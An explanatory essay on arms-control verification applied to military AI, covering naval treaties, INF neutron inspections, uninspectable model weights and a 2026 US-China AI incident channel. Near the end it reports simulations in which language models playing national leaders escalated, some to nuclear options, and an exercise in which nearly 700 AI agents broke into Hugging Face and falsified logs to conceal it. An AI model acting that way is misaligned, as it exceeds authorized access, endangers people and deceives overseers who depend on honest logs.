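The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to build or easy to mistake for civilian goods, because inspectors have to look more closely and in more places. It is also worse in closed countries that keep other secrets at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, which are large and look nothing like civilian ships.

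### What rivals managed to limit

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships in the Washington and London naval treaties. The treaties provided for no inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The treaties held down spending on such ships for over a decade, though the powers continued to arm in other ways.

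The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and conscription could quickly expand an army. Inspectors could have kept watch, as they had in Germany after 1918, but Britain refused to admit them. Its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if the French saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

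British ministers were in effect relying on the "black curtain" argument, believing that doubt about their forces protected the country better than the truth would. Secrecy may have hidden Britain's weakness, but it did not stop Germany from rearming and going to war.

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off from early in the Cold War. According to documents that Coe and Vaynman collected, the CIA warned in 1951 that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide its forces but would also expose more American secrets. It expected the Soviets to gain heavily from inspections of atomic research, and the Americans to gain more from seeing ordinary conditions in a closed country. According to a 1963 American paper, the Soviets mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for an attack on their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union was not opposed to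 inspection on principle, since in 1959 it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where visitors could not see its military secrets.

Satellites removed some of the difficulty. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964. The SALT I talks on a similar limit succeeded in 1972, once each side could count the other's missile silos from space.

These cases fit the theory well, but they cannot show how often the trade-off prevents agreement, because Coe and Vaynman do not count the agreements that states reached or failed to reach. They report that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but researchers who chose different ones might have found that mistrust or domestic politics mattered more.

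### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The most successful inspections of the Cold War enforced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not count them reliably.

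In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would look for weaknesses in its other weapons. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended dropping inspections.

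The second round, from 1985 to 1987, succeeded because both governments changed their view of the risk. The Americans proposed inspecting only one missile factory, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power. American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but thought the inspections would catch enough to deter them.

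One problem was that the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep its longer-range SS-25s. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the two looked identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, which pass through the wall of the missile's canister. Inspectors measured these neutrons from outside and could tell from the pattern which missile was inside, without opening the canister or learning how the warhead worked.

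The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued for another ten years. The treaty therefore reversed the build-up of one kind of weapon, though both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Inspections had ended 18 years earlier, so the accusation is poor evidence of how well they worked.

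### Why model weights have no neutron test

The neutron test worked because the banned and permitted missiles differed in a physical property that their owner could not easily disguise. The measurement also showed whether a missile was banned and revealed little else, as Coe and Vaynman's theory requires.

A file of model weights emits nothing an inspector could measure, and a copy on a hidden computer works as well as the original. The same weights may summarise reports for a bank and choose targets for an air force, so even an inspector who identified the file with certainty would not know whether its use was allowed.

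An inspector could use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, to confirm that a model was the one its owner had declared. The owner would not have to hand over the weights, but the fingerprint would not show what the model could do or rule out a second, undeclared model.

Reading the weights directly would not help much either. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's internal calculations how it reaches its answers, but their methods do not yet produce conclusions that all experts would accept. An inspector with a full copy of the weights would also have a working copy of the system, whereas inspectors can check a missile without taking it away.

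Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a more general explanation. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet governments have limited some technologies, including rockets, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Agreement is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is also embedded throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely at many places, and will see unrelated secrets in each. AI has both features, and companies are embedding it more deeply every year.

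#### Inspecting the parts that are visible

Large data centres are easier to inspect than model weights. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Plants that produce bomb material are few, large and slow, whereas turning the material into a bomb is a small job that a state could do quickly at many military bases. They think this is why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

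An AI agreement could follow the same pattern by limiting the largest training runs and leaving military bases alone. It would miss fine-tuning and models small enough to train elsewhere. However, *The Manhattan Trap* argued that even imperfect verification could prevent a race if both sides feared the race enough, and Coe and Vaynman's model also allows for some undetected cheating.

Many data centres belong to private companies, so an inspector would see fewer military secrets there than at a weapons factory. But those companies store their customers' data and their own most valuable research, which a rival would like to copy.

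A neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether each state was complying. Both governments would have to trust it to keep everything else secret and to keep out spies. They have good reason to hesitate, because the CIA used UN inspections in Iraq to spy.

### Measures that need no inspectors

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for a treaty limiting military AI, since governments are still deciding what they want from the technology. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and companies rather than governments lead its development. Even nuclear limits are weakening. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstandings between states without limiting weapons. They also want AI researchers to take the lead in defining what makes military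 AI dangerous and inventing ways to verify agreements.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several such measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). One is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. Others include common standards for testing military AI, areas that autonomous weapons may not enter, and strict human control over nuclear launches.

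The navies' agreement worked without inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship did. Rules about where an autonomous vessel may go, or how close it may come, would be equally easy to check. But navies could not check a promise to test software properly by watching each other's ships.

The United States launched a broader set of promises in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The declaration may improve practice among American allies, but it does little to keep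 rivals from misreading each other.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

After a US-China summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

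The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The lack of detail matters more than the difference in names. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report published three days after the announcement, notes that the White House had not set a starting date, explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or said what information each side would share.

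In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts by itself) breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

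The channel would address the danger, identified by RAND, that a government will mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. It would not reveal how many AI weapons either country had, so it would do little to slow their buildup. It could also fail when the two governments most needed it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

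#### What happened in November

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out US aims for the dialogue with China on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. He said a summit in Shenzhen later that month would advance the talks.

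Presidents Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China was less specific and promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by 21 November. The leaders' meeting may have served as the promised exchange, but it is unclear whether the experts who would run the channel have met.

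The promise Bessent described is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because it leaves open what counts as a "major" operation and whether a human who approves an attack at the start must also approve each target. A swarm of drones could choose its own targets in a small clash without breaking the promise. Neither country could easily catch the other cheating, because the same drone can operate with or without human approval.

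The agreement did not reduce competition either. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead.

### Disclosure without designs

Opponents of openness can point out that Britain had real weaknesses to hide in the 1930s, and that a stolen AI model is far more useful to a thief than a photograph of a missile. Supporters reply that a government can disclose its intentions, safeguards and accidents while keeping its designs secret. This reply is sound about copying, but rivals will find some of these disclosures more convincing than others.

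Statements of intention are the easiest to fake. The United States told the truth when it renounced germ weapons, but Soviet officials did not believe it. Unverified messages can still prevent an arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model if few states are determined to arm, but a government cannot rule out that its rival is one of those few.

Governments have more to discuss about safeguards. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five widely available language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A government could show a rival how it tests for this behaviour without handing over a model. But it would have more reason to hide the results, since a rival that knew what made a model escalate might try to trigger that behaviour. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing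 their test methods and the faults they had already fixed.

Reports of accidents are most useful if they are quick and usually honest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one country's AI agent damages another country's power grid, and the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If the responsible government reports 90% of accidents and falsely claims an accident after 30% of attacks, a report of an accident lowers the chance that the damage was deliberate from 50% to 25%. If attackers always claimed an accident, the report would give the victim no reassurance.

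Silence would also become more suspicious. With the first set of numbers, a victim that received no report would put the chance of an attack at about 88%, so a government that had not yet noticed its own accident would look guilty. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them. Even a company that wanted to report promptly might not know what had happened. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.
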